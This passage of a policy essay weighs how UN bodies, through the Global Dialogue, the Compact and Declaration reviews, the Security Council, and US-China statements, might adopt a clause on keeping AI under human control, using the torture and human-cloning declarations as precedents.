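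The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. The Panel presented its report there. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026) reports that António Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global governance mechanism that would put safety first, especially children's safety.

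The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills persist and need investment.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
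- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The Co-Chairs' list of agreements does not include loss of control or extinction. Delegates had time to raise both, since the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, lasted almost three hours. But a list of agreements omits disputed points, so it shows only that the Co-Chairs did not see loss of control as common ground, five days after the Panel had warned about it.

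The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, matters more because it comes with a negotiation. Under paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325, the Dialogue's Co-Chairs will consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for the international governance of AI, as an input to the Compact's review. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president chose the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis as Co-Chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next annual report will inform the meeting.

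Including "loss of human control" in the list of priorities would not itself be a promise, but it would let the people drafting the outcome of the review quote language that governments had already accepted. Otherwise, they would have to introduce the subject themselves and defend it. A government that wants a control commitment therefore has its first real opportunity in the next few months, well before any review begins.

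The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the new Co-Chairs use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for their consultations. That would help get loss of control on the agenda. It would do less to settle the issue, because governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them, as the Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes.

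### The two scheduled reviews

The Compact's review is due in the Assembly's 82nd session, from September 2027 to September 2028, with preparations due in the 81st session, which is now under way. States will have to decide what the review produces. A summary by the president of the Assembly would not commit states to anything, but a negotiated document could include new commitments, and leaders could use it to state the purpose of human oversight.

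States may also decide in the same review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. A government that dislikes the Panel could then agree to renew it in return for softer wording on risk, and supporters might accept because a standing panel can keep issuing warnings. Negotiators made a similar choice in 2024, when they kept a scientific panel in the Compact but dropped its early-warning function.

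The Declaration's review follows in the 83rd session, in 2028–29. It is the more natural place for a survival commitment, because the Declaration is about people who do not yet exist and leaders did not limit it to non-military matters. States could use the review to add the word "human" to the definition of future generations, or to take up the commitment to the "continued existence of humanity" that Guterres drafted in 2023. The date is a drawback because AI is advancing quickly. The Panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At the slower rate, these tasks would be about eight times as long by September 2028 as they are now.

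States could seek a control commitment in the Compact's review, where human oversight is already under discussion, and a survival commitment a year later in the Declaration's review. If the two were separate, a dispute over one could not block the other, though each text would protect humankind only in part.

### Routes that lead less far

In December 2025, states completed the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in 2003 and 2005 to spread the benefits of the internet. They gave permanent status to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion meeting, and set the next overall review for 2035. Adding a commitment through these reviews would therefore mean waiting until then.

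Action 54 of the Pact, on complex global shocks, can be used now, but it would not produce a commitment from states. In 2023 Guterres proposed an "emergency platform", a set of arrangements that he could activate to bring governments, UN agencies and companies together in a worldwide crisis. In the Pact, leaders asked him only to consider how the UN might respond better. He could use this request to plan for a major AI incident, and a good plan might stop a loss of control from spreading, but he cannot make promises on behalf of states.

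An ordinary Assembly resolution is the quickest method. Any member state can propose one, and a majority can adopt it over the objections of the rest. But a resolution adopted without consensus expresses only the will of its supporters. The Russian draft on civilian AI split the Second Committee in November 2026, and few of the world's leading AI developers are based in the countries that supported it. If a clause on human control passed in the same way, the governments that most need to make the commitment could ignore it.

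The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose new obligations on every member state. It used this power in 2004, when it adopted resolution 1540, which required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to stop companies in its territory from building AI systems that nobody can shut down.

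The Panel suggested that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", which would make it a matter for the Security Council. The Council's members met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the brief came out, and Yoshua Bengio attended. But because China and the United States each hold a veto, the Council could act only if both wanted it to, and in that case the two countries could do much of the work without it.

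### Warnings that no government has had to sign

Speakers at the UN have described the risks of AI more plainly than states have in their written texts. In July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, Guterres told members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher, spoke of a risk of human extinction, and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". In September 2025 Guterres told the Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm".

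He came closest to the idea of human control at the launch of the Panel's report in July 2026. According to UN News, he warned that governments and ordinary people would lose influence over the result if AI kept advancing and they had not agreed on common rules. He also told governments, "do not wait."

These speeches show that the danger is no longer too strange to mention in a UN chamber, but not that states are ready to act on it. The Secretary-General speaks for himself rather than for member states, and an ambassador's metaphor is not a binding commitment.

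The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced in the General Assembly on 22 September 2025, asked for much more. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. The organisers' examples included a ban on AI systems that people cannot immediately switch off once they have lost meaningful control of them. Such a ban would be a partial commitment to human control, though more precise than anything in the UN's civilian texts.

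By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. Ressa and Bengio, who also signed, now chair a Panel whose terms prevent them from recommending such an agreement in its reports. They can publish evidence that a red line is necessary, but they must leave readers to draw the policy conclusion themselves.

### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released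 after the talks included that agreement.

China's phrase is the most promising of the three. It covers all AI, civilian and military, and "always" rules out handing over control later. It is much broader than the 2024 affirmation by China and the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

There are reasons to give the phrase limited weight. China had already used nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so the phrase was not a concession won in Shenzhen. The American accounts do not include it. It also does not specify which humans are in control, so a state that used obedient AI to rule its citizens could claim to comply.

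Still, an understanding between these two governments would cover most of the field. In 2025, according to the Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, so the two countries accounted for about 88 per cent of the total. They also had 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

The obstacle to moving the phrase into a UN text may be American opposition to international governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". An American government could hold that view and still want AI under human control. A short sentence of principle that created no new institution would have the best chance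 of overcoming that objection, but it would provide no way to check whether anyone kept to it.

Relations between the United States and China are not improving either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Geneva Dialogue as one of several meetings at which the two countries drew further apart. The later Shenzhen talks may mark a change, but the statements about them are weak evidence of one because the two sides describe them differently.

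### What a clause would do on its first day

A non-binding clause would immediately affect official documents and debate, though it would not itself shut down any AI system. The Panel could report on how well the world was meeting an agreed aim. Members of parliament could ask a minister what the government had told the UN. Diplomats could reuse the wording, as they reused the Compact's phrase on human oversight in resolution 79/325, and each repetition would make it harder to drop.

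A duty to report could be practical. The Panel points to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, which aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use to manage dangerous systems. It adds that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Governments that reported their incidents to one another would learn something, even if none could punish the others.

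### The declaration against torture

Supporters of such clauses can cite the UN's work against torture as a precedent. In December 1975 the Assembly adopted, without dissent, a non-binding declaration that no state may permit or tolerate torture. Two years later, it asked the UN's human rights commission to draft a treaty based on the declaration's principles. States adopted the Convention against Torture in 1984, and more than 170 have joined it.

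A court used the declaration before the treaty existed. In 1976 a police official in Paraguay tortured to death Joelito Filártiga, the 17-year-old son of a government critic. The family later found the official living in New York and sued him there. In 1980, in *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala*, a US appeals court held that torture by officials violates international law. The judges relied in part on the 1975 declaration as evidence of what states had come to accept.

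The case shows how an unenforceable promise may become enforceable. But besides the declaration, the judges could cite treaties and the constitutions of more than 55 countries that already prohibited torture. Everyone knew what torture was, and no government openly defended it. A clause on human control would have little existing law to support it, its central term would be new, and several governments regard rapid progress in AI as a national interest. The torture declaration also took nine years to lead to a treaty, and governments still torture people.

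### The declaration on human cloning

Sceptics can cite a closer parallel, the UN's negotiations on human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings to produce babies, and almost every government agreed with the aim. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research as well. After years of deadlock the Assembly gave up on a treaty and instead adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

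The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government could read "inasmuch as" to mean that all cloning is incompatible with dignity, or that only some is. Britain, China and South Korea, which all had scientists working on cloned embryos, voted against the declaration and remained free to continue the work, and no treaty followed.

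Every complaint sceptics make about a possible AI clause also applies to this one. It had no enforcement, its wording was a vague compromise, and countries doing the research had rejected it. The same could easily happen with AI, where even fewer actors control the technology and, by the Panel's count, companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025.

Competition makes the problem worse for AI. The Panel thinks that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom among companies and countries. But a government that holds its companies back needs some assurance that its rivals are doing the same, and a promise alone provides very little. Inspections might provide more, but the Panel calls verifying what an AI system will do "an open challenge", so for now even a sincere government would have trouble proving that it had kept its word.

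### When a clause would be worth having

The torture declaration worked because states already agreed on what they were condemning, and because somebody followed it up. A human-continuity commitment could partly meet the first condition, since hardly any government would defend human extinction or say that AI ought to escape control. Follow-up would depend on the reporting duty, which negotiators would probably cut first.

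A clause might also matter more later than when states adopt it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. The Hugging Face incident was evidently not a big enough crisis, since two months after the Panel's brief, governments were split over a draft that mostly reused old wording. If a worse incident came, governments would be writing in a hurry, and a sentence they had already accepted would be an obvious place to start. This argument fails if the crisis is the loss of control itself, because there might then be no one able to negotiate.

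The cloning talks also suggest how to draft the clause. Governments were close to agreeing on a narrow ban but lost it by fighting over a wider one. The wider part of the illustrative clause is its ban on replacing humankind even with people's consent, which raises hard questions about the freedom of later generations. A government that cared most about extinction and loss of control could cover those in one sentence and peaceful replacement in another, so that states could reject the second and keep the first.
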